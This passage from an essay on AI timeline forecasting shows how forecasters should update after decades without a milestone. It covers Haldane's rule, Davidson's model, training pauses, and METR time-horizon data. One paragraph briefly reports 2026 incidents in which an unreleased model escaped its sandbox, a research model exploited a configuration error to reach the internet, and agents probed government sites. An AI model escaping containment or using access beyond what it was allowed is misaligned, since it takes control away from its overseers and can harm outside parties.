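Before the decade begins, the forecaster lists the possible explanations for a null result, gives each a probability, and estimates how likely a null result would be if that explanation were true. After a null decade, the forecaster multiplies the two numbers for each explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the new probabilities. The table shows this for an invented milestone.

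| Explanation | Before the decade | Chance of a null decade | Product | After a null decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods can reach it soon | 40% | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| It is harder than people think | 25% | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| It needs a new method | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 22% |
| It is impossible | 5% | 100% | 5% | 8% |
| Something stops the work for most of the decade | 10% | 90% | 9% | 14% |
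| Nobody would recognize a success | 3% | 100% | 3% | 5% |
| Something else prevents success | 2% | 100% | 2% | 3% |

The products add up to 62.5%, the overall chance of a null decade. An explanation becomes more probable if it implied a higher chance than that, and less probable if it implied a lower one. No explanation's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/0.625, or 1.6. Someone who raises the probability of impossibility from 5% to 50% must therefore have other evidence or have made a mistake.

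A null result also doesn't change the relative odds of explanations that gave it the same probability. The odds between "impossible" and "nobody would recognize a success" are 5 to 3 both before and after the decade, so the forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them. By 2037, for example, everyone will know whether the work stopped. If it continued, the forecaster deletes that row and rescales the others. "Harder than people think" then rises to 37% and "impossible" to 9%. If each explanation gives the same chance of a recognized success in the next decade as it did in this one, the overall chance falls from 41% to 24%.

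### How failure supports impossibility

The models that assume a fixed but unknown success rate all imply that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson tested the effect of also giving some initial weight to AGI being impossible. He gave that possibility 20% and his usual model 80%, with calendar years as trials, a start in 1956 and one virtual success.

With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance of failing in the first year is 99/100, in the second 100/101, and so on up to 162/163 in the sixty-fourth. The product of these is 99/163, or 61%. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures are certain. Bayes' rule then gives

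chance that AGI is impossible = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 99/163) = 29%

If success is possible and has a 1 in 20 chance on the first trial, the chance of 64 failures is 19/83, or 23%. Those failures raise the probability that success is impossible from 20% to 52%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on impossibility in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, with no weight on impossibility at the start | With 20% at the start |
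|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 43% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

In the last column, someone who starts out more optimistic ends up with a lower forecast. Someone who began at 1 in 50 gives AGI a 7.9% chance by 2036, while someone who began at 1 in 10 gives it 5.9%.

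Suppose two forecasters in 1956 both assume that AGI is possible. The one whose first-trial probability is 1 in 10 expects it early and gives only a 2.2% chance to its arriving between 2021 and 2036. The one who starts at 1 in 50 gives those years 5.4%. If impossibility were ruled out, the first forecaster would still have the higher forecast after 64 failures, because the failures would eliminate most of the dates that forecaster had expected and shift their probability to later ones. If both forecasters allow that AGI may be impossible, most of that probability shifts to impossibility instead. With these inputs, no first-trial probability gives a forecast above about 8.2%.

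Davidson thought the jump to 52% was implausibly large and took it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1 in 20. This is a fair way to check one's assumptions, though someone who sincerely held the assumptions behind the 52% in 1956 would have to accept it.

The jump also arises partly because the forecaster considered too few hypotheses. Giving 80% to a first-trial probability of 1 in 20 and 20% to impossibility allows for AGI being fairly easy or impossible, with little in between. Suppose the forecaster instead gives 40% to a first-trial probability of 1 in 20, 40% to 1 in 300 and 20% to impossibility. After 64 failures, the 1-in-300 hypothesis has 53% and impossibility has 32%. Most of the probability lost by the 1-in-20 hypothesis now goes to the 1-in-300 hypothesis. A forecaster who finds that a null decade has made impossibility very likely should therefore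 check whether they left out the hypothesis that AGI is possible but moderately hard.

The start date also matters. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and the count starts in 2000, there are twenty failures by 2020, and they raise the weight on impossibility from 20% to only 23%.

In his overall forecast, Davidson put 10% on AGI being impossible, and he included in that figure the view that AGI needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work would have almost no chance of success. Combining the two views is harmless for most forecasts, since both imply that AGI will not arrive soon. However, different evidence could refute them. A completed breakthrough counts against impossibility but may not count against the view that AGI needs very many breakthroughs.

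The six null years from 2021 to 2026 raise the 29% by less than one percentage point. AI progress in those years is much stronger evidence that AGI is possible.

### Reweighting models by how badly they did

Impossibility is one of several rival explanations of the failure. Davidson reweighted his other models in the same way, multiplying each one's weight by the probability it had given to the failure. Reweighting has the largest effect when some of the models are very optimistic. In each row below, the forecaster starts with equal confidence in each of the first-trial probabilities listed.

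| First-trial probabilities | Chance of AGI by 2036, with the weights left equal | With the weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 13% | 10% |
| 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.4% |

A forecaster who leaves the weights unchanged is inconsistent. For the row with models of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, equal weights in 1956 already implied a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 if it had not arrived by 2020. A forecaster who reaches 2020 and says 13% has abandoned that forecast without learning anything it hadn't already taken into account.

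The opposite mistake is to count the failure twice. Davidson insists that the initial weights must ignore the failure. Otherwise, a forecaster could mark down a model for having predicted AGI in the 1960s, then mark it down again by Bayes' rule. In the same example, the update lowers the weight of the 1-in-10 model from 50% to 17%. If the forecaster had already set its initial weight at 17% because of the failure, the update would lower it to 4%.

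Updating the weights also makes the whole forecast respond more strongly to failure than any single model does. Davidson calculated that adding about 0.2 virtual successes to each model would offset this. The correction is small, and he found that reweighting barely matters for models that start counting late, because they include few failures.

### Haldane's rule of succession

Laplace's rule can't support the conclusion that something will never happen. After n failures, it puts the chance that the next k trials all fail at (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which shrinks toward zero as k grows, however large n is. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace a long series of complaints about this. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan pointed out that if 100 cases out of 1,100 have all gone the same way, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the other 1,000 all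 doing so. Harold Jeffreys wrote that this sort of result "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's."

The remedy was to give the general law a probability of its own before looking at any cases. Etz and Wagenmakers, in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit that idea to articles by Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys from 1919 onward. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane made it specific by giving a 50% chance to the law and 50% to Laplace's assumption that every rate is equally likely.

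For a technology, the law is "this will never succeed." It gives n failures a probability of 1. Laplace's assumption gives them a probability of 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1, and

chance that it will never succeed = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

The chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule.

Applied to AGI in 2020, after 64 failures, Haldane's rule gives a 98.5% chance that it will never arrive and a 0.3% chance that it will arrive by 2036. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance by 2036. Neither forecast is sensible, because Laplace's assumption gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research, so decades of failure count heavily against it. Under Laplace's rule, the failures can only lower the estimated rate of success. Haldane's rule also allows for AGI never arriving, and the failures mostly raise the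 probability of that because it is the only alternative the rule considers.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a general version in which the rival can be less optimistic. In that version the likelihood ratio is

n/α + 1

where α sets how often the rival predicts failure. If α is 99, the rival's first-trial probability is 1 in 100. With 64 failures the ratio is 64/99 + 1, or about 1.65, and starting odds of 20 to 80 become a 29% chance of "never." This is exactly Davidson's result, so his treatment of impossibility is Haldane's rule with different starting assumptions.

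| Starting chance of "never" | Rival's first-trial probability | Chance of "never" after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 62% |
| 20% | 1 in 100 | 29% |

Replacing the rival explanation changes the answer far more than lowering the starting chance that AGI will never arrive. People who argue about whether AGI is possible usually argue about that starting chance, but how much the failures should change their forecast depends mainly on how soon they would have expected success if AGI were possible.

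Haldane's own numbers suit mathematics better than technology. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Every check tests the same statement. But a program written in 1960 and a model trained in 2026 test different methods, so the program's failure is only weak evidence about the model. There is also independent evidence that some proposed machines are impossible, such as the laws of thermodynamics for perpetual motion machines. For AGI, the independent evidence suggests that it is possible, since human brains already do the cognitive work.

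For an AI milestone, the best choice is therefore Haldane's structure with a small weight on "never" and a realistic rival. Often the forecaster can leave out "never" altogether, because most decisions depend on the next few decades, and even Laplace's rule, which gives "never" no chance, gives "not this century" a large one. Zabell (1989) gives a version of the rule for a limited number of cases, in which the chance that all n cases agree, given that the first m do, is (m + 1)/(n + 1). If the first 64 of the 144 years from 1956 to 2100 were failures, the chance that all 144 will be is 65/145, or 45%.

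### When the work stopped

A decade in which developers were not allowed to train large models is weak evidence of how hard the task is. The forecaster should count only the part of the decade in which people were really trying.

If a law halts frontier training for six of the ten years, a fast view that gave the milestone a 30% chance in a full decade gives it about 13% in the remaining four years, assuming a steady hazard rate. A null decade then lowers a 50% credence in that view to 46%, compared with 41% without the halt. If the fast view instead gave the milestone a 90% chance in a full decade, the credence would fall to 28% with the halt and 9% without it. As with a flawed test, the halt makes a larger difference to the credence when the fast view is more confident.

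Some interruptions stop more work than others. A chip shortage might keep the largest training runs from growing while researchers go on improving algorithms with the chips they have. A war might close factories in one country and increase military spending on AI in another. Counting an interrupted year as zero is right only if nearly all work stopped.

The pauses of 2026 took up very little of the decade. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls it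 has since put in place. Training had resumed by October 24, so the September pause took up less than 1% of a decade at one company.

Short pauses do little to explain a null decade, although more of them are likely. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. But even if every developer stopped for four weeks every three months, they would lose 31% of their working time. The chance of success under the fast view would drop from 30% to 22%, and a null decade would lower a 50% credence in that view to 44% instead of 41%.

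If governments and companies are more likely to halt AI when it is advancing quickly, a long pause is evidence of fast progress. OpenAI, for example, did not pause because its models were disappointing. One reason it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* was preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules.

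Suppose a six-year halt has a 40% chance if the fast view is right and a 10% chance if the slow view is right. The halt then multiplies the odds on the fast view by 4, and the four null working years multiply them by 0.87. A forecaster who started at 50% ends at 78%, so the decade has raised their credence even though the milestone did not arrive. If there is no halt and the milestone still doesn't arrive, their credence falls to 32%, rather than the 41% they would have reached if they had thought a halt equally likely on both views. A halt caused by an earthquake that destroyed chip factories would not raise their credence, since earthquakes are no more common when AI is advancing.

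### Forecasts with side conditions

Many forecasts assume side conditions, such as the absence of a war, and stating them is good practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown." They also urged companies and governments to slow down. The two positions are consistent, but if they persuade enough people, the forecast will go untested.

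Turning conditional forecasts into an overall forecast requires a probability for the condition. Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of being reached by some date without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. In late 2026 people could reasonably disagree about that 30%. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

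Side conditions matter most when a forecast places success close to the deadline. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) listed freedom from war, pandemic and depression among the requirements for its milestone. It argued that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could push it past the deadline. AI progress since 2023 has made the headline figure look far too low, but the paper stated its side conditions in advance.

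It also calculated how often such conditions fail. An event that happens once a century has about a 20% chance of happening in any twenty years, and at least one of five such events has about a 63% chance. The chance is the same for ten such events over a single decade. A forecaster who would accept any of ten such disasters as an excuse will therefore have one in most decades, even if it had nothing to do with the failure.

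### Blaming the condition afterwards

Almost every prediction depends on assumptions about effort, equipment and measurement as well as the belief being tested. When a prediction fails, logic alone cannot show whether the belief or one of the assumptions was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. Gershman (2019) argues that people can rationally keep a belief through a run of contrary evidence if they initially held it strongly and tend to adopt extra assumptions that make such evidence likely.

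A calculation shows how this works and how people can abuse it. A forecaster is 90% confident in the fast view and sees a 20% chance of a hidden bottleneck that would prevent success for the decade. A decade of null results has a 10% chance if the fast view is right and there is no bottleneck, and is certain otherwise.

| Chance of a bottleneck used in the calculation | Credence in the fast view after a null decade |
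|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 20%, as written down before the decade | 72% |
| 60%, chosen after the decade | 85% |

The rise from 47% to 72% is legitimate because the forecaster gave a bottleneck a 20% chance beforehand, and the null result then raised that chance to 57%. Going from 72% to 85% is an excuse, since the forecaster has to count the null result twice, once to raise the starting chance of a bottleneck and again in the update.

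A failed condition is a good explanation for a missed forecast only if the forecaster wrote down both the condition and its probability before the decade began. The probability matters as much as the condition, since almost anyone can point to an old sentence that mentions wars or shortages. The condition should also be worded so that an outsider can tell whether it failed. "No major disruption" is too vague, but people could check whether the world's largest training run failed to grow for two years in a row because of a law, a war or a shortage of chips.

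Experts often use less specific defenses when their predictions fail. CXO Advisory's summary of Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* lists three: they were off on timing, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. Any of these can be true. But "off on timing" describes a later forecast curve, which has to be weighed against the original using the probability the forecaster gave it at the start. "A close call" is evidence only if the forecaster would have treated a wide miss as a larger failure. The update already allows for bad luck, because a view that implied a 90% chance of success also implied a 10% chance of failure.

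Nobody can list every possible cause of failure in advance, so some explanations added later have to be legitimate. If an earthquake in 2030 destroyed the factories that make most advanced chips, it would be foolish to ignore it because no one had mentioned earthquakes in 2026. The evidence for the earthquake does not depend on the missing milestone, and the earthquake's effect on training can be estimated from chip deliveries. The forecaster should also revise the forecast in 2030, when the milestone could still arrive. If they leave it unchanged and mention the earthquake only in 2037, they have shown that they did not think it mattered much.

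The adjustment has to apply to both sides. If the earthquake removed half the decade's effort, optimists lose less credibility from the null result and skeptics gain less for predicting it.

An explanation with no evidence except the failure itself should get much less weight. In the first table, "something else" started at 2% and rose to 3% after the null decade. A forecaster who thinks of a new obstacle in 2037, without independent evidence for it, can give it at most a share of that 3%.

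Some late additions are not side conditions. If "the field spent the decade on the wrong approach" is true, then the present method could not do the job. A forecaster who had expected that method to succeed should count this as a failure of the forecast, not as evidence that the decade failed to test it.

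## Telling a slowdown in progress from a slowdown in belief

Progress in AI is a measured rate, such as the yearly gain in what systems can do, the yearly fall in the cost of a given ability, or the yearly growth in computing power. Belief is a forecaster's credence or median date. Forecasters who blame a war or a chip shortage for a missed date usually also move the date back, and readers tend to mistake this change in belief for a slowdown in progress. In 2025, several well-known forecasters moved their dates back while AI was improving faster than it had the year before.

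### How far a median date should slip

Suppose a forecaster learns nothing in a year except that the milestone hasn't arrived. The conditioning formula removes that year from the forecast curve, so the median date moves back. The size of the move depends on how the hazard rate changes over time:

slip in the median date for each null year = hazard rate now / hazard rate at the median date

The derivation uses S(t), the chance that the event has not happened by date t, and h(t), the hazard rate at t. After a null result up to T, the median is the date m at which S(m) = S(T) / 2. As T moves forward, S(T) falls at the rate h(T) × S(T), so S(m) must fall at half that rate, which is h(T) × S(m). S(m) falls at the rate h(m) × S(m) per year that m moves, so m moves h(T) / h(m) times as fast as T.

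If the hazard rate is known and constant, the median arrival date moves one year later with each null year. At 2% a year, that date is always about 34 years away. Someone who believes in a constant chance of 3.4% a year is consistent in saying "twenty years" every year, even though people joke about technologies that are always twenty years off.

If the rate is constant but unknown, as in Davidson's model with one virtual success, the median wait is N + n − 1 years, where 1/N is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures so far. Each null year adds one to n, so the median wait grows by a year. The wait also starts a year later, so the median date moves two years later. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the median in 2020 was 2183, and ten more null years would have moved it to 2203. With v virtual successes, each null year delays the median date by roughly 2^(1/v)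 years, so the delay is smaller for someone who holds the first estimate more firmly. It is 1.4 years with two virtual successes and four years with half of one.

If the event is certain to happen before a known end date, and equally likely at any time until then, the median is always halfway between the present and that date, so it slips by half a year per null year. For arrival between the start of 2027 and the end of 2056, the median begins at the start of 2042 and moves to the start of 2047 after a null decade. If the forecaster gives those thirty years only an 80% chance, the median also slips by half a year per null year, but only for 22.5 years. After that, less than half of the remaining probability lies inside the thirty years, and the median jumps past 2056.

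A forecast that extends a trend slips even less. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes a simple one for the automated coder. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He also estimated that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working twenty times as fast. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If January 2028 arrives without an automated coder and the gain has kept doubling on schedule, the date is still May 2028. If the doubling time had instead risen to ten months in August 2026, the date would be early 2030.

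| What the forecaster assumes | Hazard rate over time | Slip in each null year |
|---|---|---|
| A steady trend toward a known threshold | Near zero, then high | Almost none |
| Certain arrival, evenly spread before a known end | Rises | Half a year |
| A known, constant yearly chance | Constant | One year |
| A constant but unknown chance, one virtual success | Falls | Two years |

Progress has not slowed in any of these cases, so a receding date is not by itself evidence of a slowdown. The date can slip even further when a forecaster is unsure which scenario they are in. Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, would lower his chance of an automated coder by January 2035 from 80% to 50% if January 2030 passed without one. His median would then have moved six years, from January 2029 to January 2035, in less than three and a half years, only because the null result had ruled out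 his fastest scenarios.

Anyone comparing an old forecast with a new one should therefore first condition the old one on the null result. Only the remaining difference reflects other evidence or a change in the forecaster's method.

### When the inputs slow

A real slowdown affects a forecast differently. The forecaster described earlier is evenly split between a fast view, in which every 1% increase in the largest training run might produce the milestone, and a slow view, in which no increase can. The largest run may grow 2.5-fold a year, or only 1.49-fold if spending stays flat.

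| Yearly growth, 2027 to 2036 | Credence in the fast view after a null decade | Chance in 2037–2046 at the same growth | Chance in 2037–2046 at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.49-fold | 40% | 13% | 24% |

The slow decade contains fewer attempts, so its null results leave the forecaster more confident in the fast view than a faster decade's would. But the forecast for the next ten years is lower, because those years will also contain fewer attempts.

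Part of the fall in the forecast comes from slower progress and part from a change in belief. At the start of 2027, the forecaster expected 2.5-fold growth and gave the milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2036. If growth then slowed and the decade passed without the milestone, the forecast for the following decade would be 13%, a fall of 17 points. Six of those points come from a change in belief, since the forecast would be only 24% even if growth recovered in 2037. The other eleven come from slower progress, and faster growth would restore them.

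A slowdown in one input also doesn't necessarily slow progress in capability. The computing power of the AI chips sold has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023, but models have improved faster over the same period, according to the best measurements of what they can do.

### GPT-5 and the forecasts of August 2025

The best known of those measurements is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

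When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research forecaster whose change of mind illustrated conservation of expected evidence, had thought a model might reach eight hours by then. He revised his forecast for AI that could fully automate AI research and development.

| Full automation of AI research and development | At the start of 2025 | In August 2025 |
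|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Progress had sped up, though less than Greenblatt had expected. By his own figures, the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

The null result explains very little of his revision. Even if he had given full automation a 2% chance of arriving in the first eight months of 2025, ruling out those months would have lowered his 25% estimate by only 1.5 points and his 50% estimate by one. The rest of the revision came from his judgment about the pace of progress. He moved ten points of probability out of the years before 2029, five to the following four years and five to later dates. If his curve kept rising at the same rate after 2033, his median moved about eight months later, roughly the amount of time that had passed.

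He also explained how he reached the 15%. The first milestone was models that succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. He gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because it would require task length to double every 96 days. He guessed that the doubling time over the next two years would be about 170 days. He thought automated research engineering would probably come more than a year after the first milestone, and full automation another three to eighteen months later.

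A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have built to be cheap to run rather than to set records. Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write up the year so far. That is a fair defense, but he did draw on the latest models when he noted that the data were consistent with a one-time jump in April, when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress at closer to the historical rate.

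METR's figures at the time supported this reading. It had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5, which came out just under four months later. Those two points imply a doubling time of about 204 days. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and measured both models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of 137 days. The apparent return to the old rate disappeared when METR changed the tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so neither pair of points could have settled the question.

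### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median for the scenario's explosive phase had already moved to 2028.

The table gives the later medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The 2025 and January 2026 figures for AGI come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

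| Date of the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
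| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In the nine months between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Even under the model with an unknown rate and one virtual success, the median would move only a year and a half over that period, and a forecaster who expects a fast trend to continue should see almost no change. Most of the movement must therefore have come from something other than the null result.

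Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The scenario had assumed a large acceleration, so progress could fall short of it and still be faster than in 2024. Lifland's reasons for moving his median were mostly about method. He had corrected errors in the group's model in July, and he cited evidence of "downlift," meaning that AI tools had slowed programmers down. In November he moved his median again because of early results from a replacement model. None of these reasons was a measured slowdown in AI progress, and METR's data since the start of 2024 showed time horizons doubling every 109 days on its old tasks and every 89 days on its new ones.

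Newspapers made the retreat look larger. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity." According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian and several other papers had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with the output of the new model, whose website used Lifland's settings by default. Such a comparison can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind, because it doesn't keep the person, the milestone and the statistic the same on both sides.

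An unchanged date can also be misleading. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the wait it implied shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. A forecaster with a constant hazard rate would have moved the date to 2029, so keeping it at 2027 meant he was becoming more confident that AGI was close.

The forecasts reversed direction in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and AGI by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's new tasks, added recent models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year after seeing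 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a simple extrapolation with a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Because it is a judgment about the target, a forecaster should record it separately from the change in measured pace.

The August revision was small. The group added two forecasts to the one based on time horizons, one using programmers' speed and the other company revenue, and all three gave similar dates. It also estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April.

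In November the group sharply changed its forecast because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

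Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and 80% of the gain comes from AI, the speedup from AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's, a speedup that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an AI able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029 at 50%. The whole group now thought such an AI was likely in 2027. Their forecasts for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

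A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model should substantially change its users' forecasts if the measurement is right. But this measurement is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. An estimate of 1.4 would make the AI-driven speedup about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the benchmark figure matters to the conclusion.

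Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that others were surprised, since the companies had been reporting such speedups for months. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The point is a useful check on any large update, because the forecaster should have updated earlier if the evidence was already public.

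Within nineteen months, Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, then to about 2027. The measured pace of progress increased throughout, even though his forecast was moving later for most of 2025.

### How far to trust the time horizon

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, compared with the 170 days Greenblatt had expected. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, models would reach two working weeks around May 2027, rather than at the start of 2028 as Greenblatt had forecast.

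The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR hired better people for the harder tasks, which would change it.

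The choice of tasks matters more. METR's switch to 228 tasks shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, from 165 days to 131. Greenblatt has the doubling time falling by 27%, from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025. Changing the test can therefore shift the estimate almost as much as a real change of pace, so joining figures from an old test and a new one requires measuring some of the same models on both.

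Multiplying task length by the same factor can require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of an hour. About three of the four doublings between them fell below 30 minutes. The doubling time then shortened even as horizons moved into the range where difficulty rises with length, so models' underlying ability was probably accelerating more than the chart suggests. Conversely, if horizons reached a range where difficulty rises steeply, the doubling time would lengthen without any slowdown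 in research.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem has no complete solution, because there is no scale on which a unit always represents the same amount of improvement. He is right that nobody can state the overall speed of AI progress. But forecasters can still say whether a specific measure is rising faster or slower than before, provided they don't treat it as a measure of overall progress.

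METR's tasks also favor work that a program can check. Its November tests included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so fast progress on those problems may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

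Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related criticism using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, benchmark scores imply time horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google observed. A constant gap would not affect the estimated growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is a short record, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. More data of this kind would still help forecasters, because it could reveal a slowdown in useful work that the benchmarks miss.

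### The AI winters

Historians call two periods "AI winters", one beginning in the mid-1970s and the other in the late 1980s, when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government withdrew most of its support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not achieved what was promised, and British funding shrank. After 1987 the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, along with much of the business in expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by human specialists.

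Measured progress appears to have fallen much less than belief did. Chess provides one of the few continuous records. In 1967, the program Mac Hack could compete with amateur tournament players. Belle became the first program to earn a US master's title in 1983, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The price of computing also kept falling through both AI winters.

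Chess doesn't represent the rest of AI well, because faster hardware improved chess programs almost automatically. Machine translation had no comparable record of improvement, and its researchers lost much of their funding. In such areas, people put in less effort because they had lost confidence, so the years without results that followed were weaker evidence that the goal was hard. A critic in 1980 who counted every year since 1966 as a full test of machine translation would have included years when few people were working on it.

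### Deciding whether a trend has changed

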